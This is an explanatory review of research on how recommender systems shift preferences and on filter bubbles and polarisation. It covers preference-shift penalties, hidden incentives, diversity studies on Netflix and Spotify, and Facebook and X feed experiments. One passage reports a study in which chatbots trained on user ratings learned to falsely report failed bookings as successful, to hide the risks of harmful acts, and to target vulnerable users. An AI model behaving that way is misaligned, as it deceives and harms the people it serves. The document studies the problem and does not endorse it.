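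Someone could also deliberately design a recommender to influence its users. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated systems with rewards designed to polarise or depolarise people, but did not claim that any company does this.

### Estimating the change before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies forecast how a new recommender would change people before releasing it, and train it to avoid changes that nobody has judged acceptable.

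The forecast starts with logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what people chose. The logs don't record preferences, so a neural network estimates from each person's history how likely each possible set of preferences is. The researchers must assume in advance a formula that converts preferences into the chance of choosing each item on offer. They train the network until those chances fit the choices people made.

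To test a new recommender, the team gives it someone's history and lets it select the next set of items. A model of the user then simulates a choice, and the team adds that choice to the history and repeats the process. By doing many runs, the team can forecast how a whole population's preferences would change. The method needs logs from varied recommenders, because the user model has to predict how people would respond to selections unlike those they have been shown before.

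A forecast doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues mark out a "trust region" of changes they are fairly confident are safe, instead of defining bad changes directly. Their two reference points are the preferences the person started with and those the person would have developed if the service had shown items at random. They call the changes that would occur under random recommendations "natural preference shifts".

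Next, they take the items that the person chose under the new recommender and work out how much each version of the person would have valued them:

Score = value to the person now + value to the person at the start + value to the person after random recommendations

If a listener loves her new playlist but wouldn't have liked it earlier, or after hearing random songs instead, the playlist scores well on the term for her current preferences and badly on the others. Ashton and Franklin criticise this kind of benchmark for ignoring whether someone wanted to change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because no list of safe changes is complete.

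They tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Each user's preferences were a position on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. Around 80 and 270 degrees, users chose more consistently, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The users also adapted to the service, shifting towards preferences that they expected it to satisfy. The team compared myopic systems, which maximise only the immediate score, with systems that used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over time. They trained one of each kind on engagement alone and another of each kind on the combined score, and they call the second method penalised training.

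| | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users now (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value to users at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value to users after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the myopic system and drove users into one small region of the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing had no value to them. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but not as far. With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both reference points.

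The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, though few companies would agree. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the myopic system. The penalised systems also had an advantage in the comparison, because they were trained on the same total that the team used to compare the systems. Their high totals show that the penalty works as its designers intended, but whether users would be better off depends on how good the two reference points are.

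A real company can't look up its users' true preferences, so it would have to train and evaluate its system with the forecasting model. In that version of the experiment, the penalised system still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised system. The forecasting model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than double the true figure, and so badly understated how much that system had changed users' preferences.

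The researchers say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. They also note that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Would a short horizon be enough?

Companies could try to remove the incentive by training only on immediate responses. In the example with two topics, such a system would always show A. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the way engineers choose between systems can bring the incentive back. They call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it, given enough training.

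In one simple experiment, a learner chooses to cooperate or defect in each round of a game. Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner trained only on the current round should always defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way did. The researchers then trained many such learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better, so they were copied. Cooperation often became the dominant choice, even though each learner was still trained only on the current round.

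Even without this selection, one common algorithm cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous choice, so it associated cooperating with the good results of cooperating in the previous round. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any behaviour that gives up reward now to change the situation later.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing articles on a topic increased people's interest in it, and people used the service more if they liked its top article. Selecting the learners that best predicted clicks produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed people's interests more and the mix of users faster. Often only one type of user remained. A service can thus become better at predicting its audience because unpredictable people leave, even if nobody's tastes change.

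The researchers tried moving the learners between separate copies of the simulated world, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the games but not in the news service.

Companies select systems in a similar way when they test two versions of a ranker on users for several weeks and keep the one that brings more people back. If one version brings more people back by changing what they like, the company is more likely to keep it, even if both versions were trained on immediate clicks. This is an inference from the simulations, and whether it happens depends on how much the versions differ in their effects on people.

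Influencing people can also raise a system's ratings within a single exchange. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, mostly in conversations of one or two turns. When a flight booking failed, the chatbot learned to say it had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. This resembles the recommender problem because the chatbot raised its later ratings by changing what the user did.

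In a simulated therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. This would barely show in an average across all users.

Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking at all. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not significantly increase the harm.

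The users in these experiments were language models, which the researchers designed to give ratings that a chatbot could exploit. A recommender that selects posts by other people also has fewer ways to influence someone than a chatbot that writes every reply. Still, the experiments show that a short horizon offers little protection when the reward is a person's immediate reaction.

### How far ahead do real systems look?

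Commercial recommenders have used reinforcement learning for years. Kasirzadeh and Evans name Facebook as an adopter, and Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta. But a recommender can use the technique without planning far ahead. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, report that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to align recommendations with a separate ranking model, not to maximise long-term reward. They add that the models that search for candidates are usually trained to predict the next item.

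Matveev and colleagues at the Russian internet company VK built a music recommender that plans over a listening session. Its reward combines likes with the share of each track that someone plays. It multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.9 for each track, so a like ten tracks later counts for about a third as much as a like now. They tested it on recorded data with simulated responses, not on listeners.

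Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has gone further with live users. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe changes the company has made to its home feed, related Pins, search and notifications. Its ranking models now predict both the immediate response to a Pin and what the Pin will lead to later in the same session, such as saves, downloads and screenshots. These predictions go into a weighted sum like the one X uses.

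The company wants people to return over the following weeks, but Wang and colleagues explain why they don't train directly on return visits. These visits are infrequent and come late, and it is hard to tell which of many recommendations led to them. Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of data, and there is an enormous number of items to choose from. They therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later visits, and trained models in the usual way to predict that behaviour.

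In a test on Pinterest's home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots increased sessions with a meaningful action, such as a save or a search, by 0.36%, and weekly users by about 0.1%. These gains were small, but at Pinterest's scale they could still involve a lot of people.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month Pinterest experiment with about 12 million users in each group. In the experiment, the ranking model also learned to predict whether people would return to a saved Pin within a day or within seven days. Clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

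*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes a different way to assign credit for later engagement, which a global streaming service is exploring. A language model reads someone's later activity and judges which events each recommendation helped to bring about, possibly days afterwards. So far, the researchers have evaluated this on past logs. In a separate test of their method, they compared a version that considered five recent windows of activity with one that considered the full history. The full-history version extended sessions from about 12 recommendations to the maximum of 30. These longer sessions raised the total reward, even though the average reward for each recommendation fell from 0.546 to 0.442.

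Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that live systems take into account users' behaviour over the next session or week, mostly through ordinary predictions instead of full reinforcement learning. A week is too short to capture much of the benefit of changing a taste that takes months to form, though companies publish only part of what they do and some may use longer periods. Predictions of later behaviour may also reflect who the users are more than how the recommendation affected them. For example, people who save many Pinterest Pins after seeing a recipe may save many anyway.

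Optimising a recommender for longer-term results can broaden people's interests rather than narrow them. Pinterest found that retention depends partly on users finding new reasons to visit, so in training it tried doubling the weight of examples where someone engaged with a Pin outside their established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Pinterest's engineers count that as a success, though we can't tell from the figures whether those users are glad of the change.

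## Does personalisation narrow what people listen to and watch?

Personalisation can narrow what each person plays while widening what the audience plays as a whole, which is one reason studies of the question seem to disagree. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all play the same four genres until a service starts to personalise their playlists. If each then plays only two genres, and no two of them share a genre, each person's range has halved while the group's has grown from four genres to six.

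| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | jazz, folk, rock, pop | jazz, blues |
| Ben | jazz, folk, rock, pop | rock, metal |
| Cleo | jazz, folk, rock, pop | folk, classical |
| Genres per listener | 4 | 2 |
| Genres across all three | 4 | 6 |

Individual diversity, the variety within one person's listening, has fallen from four genres to two, while aggregate diversity, the variety across everyone's listening, has risen from four to six. Ana may be stuck listening to the same kinds of music, but blues musicians have gained a listener.

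A recommender can broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what the group consumes. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, describe four people who each consume a different item until a recommender leads them all to the same two. Each person then consumes two items instead of one, but the group as a whole consumes two instead of four.

Results also depend on how researchers measure diversity. Many use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets the same number of plays and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all the plays. It doesn't measure whether people play the same things, since it would be 0 even if everybody played every song equally often. It also ignores how similar the items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that such measures give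 the same score to someone who plays two Beatles songs and someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

### How popular items become more popular

Collaborative filtering recommends what similar people have chosen, so it favours items that already have an audience. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) modelled this effect in a market with two products, such as songs A and B. Listeners choose one after another. Without recommendations, each would pick A with probability p. With probability r, a listener instead accepts the service's recommendation, the song that similar listeners have played more.

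Chance of playing A = (1 − r) × p + r, if A is ahead

Chance of playing A = (1 − r) × p, if B is ahead

Suppose a service recommends whichever of two items, A or B, has more plays. If 70% of listeners would choose A unaided and half of all choices follow the recommendation, A's share of plays settles at 85% when A stays ahead and at 35% when B does. B ends up ahead about 27% of the time, even though most people prefer A, because a few early plays can put B in front and the recommendations then keep it there.

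Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 consumers and 50 products with working recommenders. Consumers knew only some of the products at first. A recommendation made them aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. Standard collaborative filtering raised the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.81. A version that marked down popular products still raised it to 0.74, even though the average consumer bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67. Consumers were discovering products that were new to them, but that others had already found.

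A list of the five best sellers raised the Gini coefficient further, to 0.85. A recommender can therefore spread sales more widely when it replaces a best-seller list, but the same recommender could concentrate them in a market without one. Much of the disagreement about personalisation arises because researchers compare it with different alternatives.

Retraining a recommender on the behaviour it has influenced can also make people's choices more alike. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) tested this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using 100 simulated users who each chose one item per round. They paired similar users and measured each pair's overlap by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They then compared this with the same users' overlap under an ideal recommender that knew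 their tastes exactly.

When the researchers trained each recommender only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than their tastes justified, then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it every round, this excess similarity grew steadily, and users got no more value from what they chose. The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. Tastes were fixed throughout, so behaviour can converge without preferences changing.

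Chaney and colleagues don't think all convergence is bad, since two people who love the same albums should both hear about them. Their simulation made users choose something every round, but a real person who gets poor recommendations can search for something else or close the app.

### What personalisation does to viewing on Netflix

Netflix has since compared its current recommender with simpler ones. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of about two million American users among some 7,000 films and series over 35 days in early 2025. On each day, a user watches one title or nothing, depending on how much each title appeals:

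Appeal = fit with the user's current tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

The model infers tastes from the order in which someone has watched titles. The bonus a title gets from being recommended varies by title and by position on the home page, with a separate value for the large banner at the top. This bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends thrillers mainly to people who would probably watch thrillers anyway. The researchers therefore compared users who were similar according to the recommender but saw different titles. These differences arose partly because Netflix shows some titles at random to learn about them.

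The researchers tested the model in a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users. In each group, Netflix showed more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of a random selection of other titles. The researchers then measured how many of the views lost by the demoted titles went to each of the other titles, and how many people watched nothing instead. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with these results.

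Everyone in the experiment kept personalised recommendations, so the researchers estimated their value by using the model to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with three simpler ones. One was a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that Netflix used about ten years earlier.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration (HHI) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
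| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it mostly reflects the biggest hits. Four titles with equal shares give an HHI of 0.25, while one title with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same HHI, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.9 in the second. A 42.5% rise in the HHI therefore means a 30% fall in this number. The Gini coefficient hardly changes, probably because most titles in a catalogue of 7,000 attract few viewers under any system.

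In these simulations, Netflix's current recommender spreads viewing almost as widely as random selection does. The older method also personalises, but it concentrates viewing nearly as much as showing everyone the same hits does. These results support Fleder and Hosanagar's warning about collaborative filtering, but suggest that newer systems can largely avoid the problem.

On Netflix, moderately popular titles, which appeal to a sizeable but specific group, gained more from targeting than hits or obscure titles did. For a typical title, researchers compared the users Netflix chose to show it to with average users who did not see it. About 51% of the difference in viewing arose because the chosen users were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% arose because the recommendation influenced them more than it would have influenced others, and only 7% came from the effect of showing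 the title to an average user.

Zielnicki and colleagues measured only aggregate diversity, so every user may have watched a wider range than before, or each may have settled into a different niche, as Ana, Ben and Cleo did. Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and the sixth was a paid contractor, but the checks against the experiment give some reason to trust the model.

### Podcasts and playlists on Spotify

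Holtz and colleagues measured both kinds of diversity in a podcast experiment on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, they studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. One group saw podcasts that a model chose based on their music listening and demographic details, and the other saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

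Personalisation led people to play 28.9% more podcasts, mainly because 36% more people tried one. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual diversity was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. This was measured with Shannon entropy, which is 0 if all of someone's listening falls in one category and rises as it spreads over more. Aggregate diversity, measured by how far each listener's mix of categories differed from the average mix, was 6% higher. The table of three listeners shows the same pattern.

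The fall in individual diversity is less certain than the size of the study suggests. The personalised row attracted extra listeners, so the two groups of listeners contained different kinds of people. The researchers allowed for this by estimating the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group, and still found a fall. But the listeners personalisation brought in played only about 1.5 podcasts each. For someone who plays one show, the diversity score depends entirely on how many category labels its maker chose. *World's Best Parents* has four labels and would count as varied listening on its own, while a show with one label would score zero. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall comes from such labelling.

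The effects shrank quickly after the experiment. Holtz and colleagues conclude that people went back to their usual habits once the personalised recommendations stopped. Spotify also gave the personalised row to everyone in late May, so both groups had the same recommendations in later comparisons. Either way, two weeks of personalisation did not appear to change people's tastes for long. Willingness to listen to electronic music similarly faded in Porcaro and colleagues' study.

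Holtz and colleagues report that another field experiment, by Lee and Hosanagar in 2019, found the opposite pattern, with a recommender leaving individual diversity unchanged or higher and reducing aggregate diversity. The two teams studied different algorithms in different settings. Lee and Hosanagar also measured how sales were spread over products, while the main Spotify results concern categories, so both findings can be right.

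For music, the largest study covers more than 100 million paying Spotify users, who played songs around 70 billion times in July 2019. Anderson and colleagues placed every song on a map with 40 dimensions, where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together. They scored each person by how tightly their songs clustered, calling people with tight clusters specialists and those with widely spread songs generalists.

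Anderson and colleagues found that almost everyone's listening on Spotify was more varied when they chose the music themselves, by searching or playing their own collections, than when they used Spotify's playlists and radio. People whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to rely less on Spotify's selections. Neither finding shows that recommendations narrow what people listen to, because people may choose a playlist when they want similar songs, such as for a run, and search when they want to explore. The study also counted playlists made by Spotify's human editors as algorithmic listening, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

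Human selection doesn't guarantee variety either. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of listener. French radio stations repeated songs more than most listeners did, but often played more music by less popular artists.

### Supply and demand

A person's listening or viewing can narrow because the service offers less variety or because the person wants less. *PersonaAct* (2026), an audit of Chinese short-video apps, gives evidence about what the service offers. It used software to imitate two kinds of viewer on new Bilibili accounts. After 800 interactions, the diversity of the recommended videos had fallen by 20% for one and 40% for the other. Some fall is inevitable, because a service with no data on a new user has to start by recommending a bit of everything.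 Two simulated viewers also can't show how common the larger fall is, or whether a real person would have got bored and searched for something else.

Evidence from real users is more mixed. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports that TikTok recommended videos with fewer and fewer likes as it learned about each user, which suggests a move from general hits to niche interests. Users might see a narrow range of videos within one session but a diverse range over time, such as ten baking videos on Monday and ten about trains on Tuesday.

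*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) followed users for seven days and compared the share of video categories each person interacted with to the median. Narrowing stayed roughly stable among people who watched at least three videos a day and increased among those who watched fewer. Interactions depend on both what the app showed and what people chose, so this result can't show how much each contributed to the narrowing.

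Holtz and colleagues looked for a change in demand by examining podcasts people played from outside the home page, for example by searching. The experiment had not altered those parts of the app, but individual diversity there was still 3.3% lower in the personalised group. The researchers suggest that recommendations may affect what people seek out for themselves. A simpler explanation is that people found a show in the personalised row and later returned to it through their library, without any change in what they wanted.

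Services can also deliberately vary what they recommend. Deezer, a French music service, gives each user five "Daily Mix" playlists a day. According to *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026), Deezer builds them from groups of similar artists, choosing groups that suit the user but differ from one another, and mixes familiar tracks with new ones. A single playlist may therefore be narrow even though the five together are varied. The description doesn't show whether people listen to all five or keep returning to their favourite.

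Findings from one group of listeners may not apply to another. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) found that Deezer users in France, Germany and Brazil ranged from those who played no music from their own country to those who played nothing else. In LFM-2b, another dataset of listening histories, few people played mostly local music. A recommender tested on LFM-2b could seem to have little effect on devoted fans of local music because the dataset contains so few of them.

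Joining a streaming service affects listening separately from personalisation. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people played a wider range of music after they joined Spotify. Once the researchers allowed for this wider range, they also found that listeners had become less similar to each other. However, joining also gives people a vast catalogue at no extra cost per song, which could widen listening by itself. Personalisation may therefore still have made listening narrower than it would have been with the catalogue alone.

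### Is narrowing a loss to people who chose it?

A listener who wants only baroque music loses little if a service stops suggesting hip-hop. Some people do seem to prefer a narrow range, since Anderson and colleagues found that the diversity of a person's listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart. In a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, they reordered the songs in playlists devoted to particular decades. Ordering songs by similarity to the listener's taste, rather than by popularity, increased plays by 26% among people who listened to a narrow range of music and by 10% among those who listened more widely.

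Generalists, who listen to more varied music than specialists, are more likely to stay with Spotify. Among highly active users, the share of specialists who had left a year later was 3 percentage points above the overall average, while the share of generalists was 7 points below it. Varied listening might make people happier with the service, or people who love music might both explore more and keep their subscriptions. Zielnicki and colleagues cite this research to argue that diversity matters to Netflix, but the research is about variety within one person's listening, whereas they measure how viewing is spread across the catalogue.

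Whether someone has chosen a narrow range also depends on what they know about the alternatives. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, people can keep mistaken views of their own tastes because they rarely encounter some items separately. A listener who has never heard jazz hasn't chosen to avoid it in the way that someone who tried it and disliked it has.

In a 53-day study by Slokom and Bellogin (2026), 22 people could switch whenever they liked between personalised film suggestions and a list in which 60% of the titles came from a range of genres. They clicked on 65.4% of the personalised suggestions and 62.1% of the varied ones. *Beyond Centralization* concludes that users prefer personalisation, but with only 1,867 recommendations in total, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

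Recommendations that strongly influence people's choices can lead them away from what suits them best. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, recommendations that mainly informed people about products helped them find ones closer to their tastes. When people were much more likely to buy a product because it was recommended, they bought more but often passed over products that suited them better. They may still have benefited if the recommendation saved them a long search.

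Fleder and Hosanagar also observe that more than individual taste is at stake. Watching the same film as other people has value if it gives them something to talk about, so viewers can lose that benefit when each gets a better match and no two have seen the same film.

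## Do filter bubbles shape political views?

In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the MIT Media Lab, looked forward to what he called the "Daily Me", a newspaper that software would assemble for a single reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the phrase as a warning in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that people who read only what they had picked in advance would seldom come across views they disagreed with, and would share fewer experiences with other citizens.

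The activist Eli Pariser gave the worry its current name in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). Pariser, who is on the left, had deliberately kept conservative friends on Facebook, then noticed that their posts had vanished from his feed. He had clicked more often on links from liberal friends, and Facebook's software had adjusted the selection. Readers of the Daily Me would choose their own filter, but Pariser argued that nobody chooses to enter a filter bubble, that each person is alone in theirs, and that they can't see what it leaves out.

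The claim that filter bubbles shape political views has three parts: personalisation narrows the political material people see, the narrower material changes their opinions, and the change lasts. Each part could be true while the next is false. For example, a feed full of one party's posts may have little effect on someone who already votes for that party and reads the same arguments elsewhere.

### Does personalisation narrow what people see of politics?

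Much of the research concerns YouTube. Researchers audit it with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that watch videos and record what the site recommends. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions. The first video on the home page was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing accounts, and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing ones. About 16% of the very left-wing accounts and 8% of the very right-wing ones got a video from the other side. As accounts followed one recommendation to the next, the videos became only slightly more extreme. On the right, they moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist,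 conspiratorial or otherwise problematic supplied at most 2.5% of recommendations, but over 32% of the accounts encountered them.

Audit results differ partly because audits test different things. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that six of seven studies implicated recommendations in leading viewers towards extremist videos. But many audits use accounts with no viewing history, so they can't measure personalisation, and the fake accounts used in audits have no tastes of their own. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) gave bots the viewing histories of real users, then had some of them follow YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. These bots watched less partisan videos than the real users had, and the gap was larger for heavy viewers of partisan videos. This suggests that people's own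 choices contributed more to partisan viewing than the recommendations did.

Most of what people see on Facebook comes from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. But only 20.6% of American users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from such sources, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The primer covers studies that Meta, which owns Facebook, ran with outside academics around the 2020 election.

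In one of those studies, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of posts in Facebook's usual feed and 48.1% in a chronological feed. Sources from the other side supplied 20.7% and 18.7%, respectively. The usual feed contained more of both, and the ratio between them was about 2.6 to 1 in both feeds. For links to political news, the evidence seems closer to Pariser's account. Another Meta study, covering 208 million users, found that liberals and conservatives overlapped less in the stories they saw than in the stories they could have seen. Ranking and people's own networks both contributed to this gap.

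Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a different effect of ranking on X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They collected the first 100 posts that people would see in each of the site's two feeds in 2023. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts shown to Democrats in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2% and 52.4%.

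X's algorithm therefore slightly widened the range of political posts that Democrats saw. It promoted activists from each user's own side more strongly than activists from the other, but overall it tilted everyone's feed in the same direction. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* also reports a Republican skew in TikTok's recommendations. Such a tilt could matter a great deal in an election, but it is not a filter bubble, because it doesn't depend on what each user already believes.

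The first part of Pariser's claim therefore holds only in a weak form. Recommendations favour a user's political side, especially on YouTube's home page, but they seldom exclude the other side. Much of this slant comes from the accounts people follow and the videos they choose.

### Does a narrower selection change opinions?

Researchers look for two kinds of polarisation. Ideological polarisation means people's positions on issues move further apart. Affective polarisation means they feel warmer towards their own party, colder towards the other, or both. Surveys usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

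For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched and one took the other. The rest saw two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about the issue a week before and right after.

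The slanted lists raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but opinions hardly changed. The exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 to 1, slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates whose first video was conservative 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving a single step on every five-point question.

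The fourth experiment tested the effect of rabbit holes, runs of recommendations that grow more extreme as someone watches. Liu and colleagues had found no such escalation in YouTube's real recommendations, so they created it. Some participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that became more extreme, while others watched a sequence that stayed equally extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect. Moderates' views did shift modestly depending on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos, so the experiment could detect persuasion when it occurred.

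Twenty-three minutes is short compared with years of using YouTube, but long for this type of research. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in one leading journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments changed people's opinions. The more serious limitation is that the recommendations did not draw on anyone's viewing history. The study compared a more one-sided list with a balanced one, and making recommendations more one-sided is only part of what personalisation might do.

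Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to Pariser's idea in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*. They built working news recommenders that selected articles by each reader's political orientation and interest in politics, and tried them on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, a recommender that favoured readers' own politics increased ideological polarisation among moderates. It did not increase affective polarisation.

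In the German experiment, a balanced recommender reduced affective polarisation among moderates but increased it among people with extreme views, compared with a random selection of news. Showing everyone more of the other side could therefore worsen polarisation among the people designers might most want to reach.

Both teams found signs that a slanted selection can shift moderates' views, which makes sense because people with firm views have probably heard most of the arguments already. But Pariser worried mostly about people who start with a political leaning that the software detects and reinforces, and the evidence of an effect on them is weaker.

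For three months around the 2020 election, Meta researchers cut what some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. According to Iyer, this had no measurable effect on eight prespecified attitudes, including affective polarisation. Most of the replacement posts came from sources on neither side, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of seeing less from like-minded sources, rather than more from opposing ones.

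### Changing the whole feed

Other experiments replaced the ranking or removed a particular type of post. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while others kept the usual one. Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services.

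On Facebook, the chronological feed also raised the share of posts people saw from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut the uncivil posts they saw by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues, knowledge of the news or political participation. The study was large enough to detect average changes in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations (SD), so a big average effect over those months is unlikely.

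Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar comparison on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the assignment turned the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

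Turning on personalised recommendations shifted an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (uncertainty range 0.04 to 0.21). Neither turning them on nor turning them off had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported. The change in attitudes appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

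Changing how many hostile posts people saw did change how they felt about the other party in one experiment. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved such posts down in some people's feeds and added them to other people's. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

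The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, while people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The margins of error run from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first group and 0.2 to 4.8 for the second, so both effects could be tiny. But the effects went in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts affected people's feelings. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people with little politics in their feeds, who would presumably have changed less.

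In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of changes for longer. They enrolled 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and altered most participants' feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Five alternative rankings variously promoted constructive posts or posts likely to appeal across party lines, demoted toxic ones or added reliable news. Taken together, the rankings lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

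That effect is so small that the 2020 Meta study could easily have missed one of the same size. The findings of "no significant change" on Facebook and "a significant reduction" across three sites are therefore compatible. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on computers, not phones, which also limited the effect.

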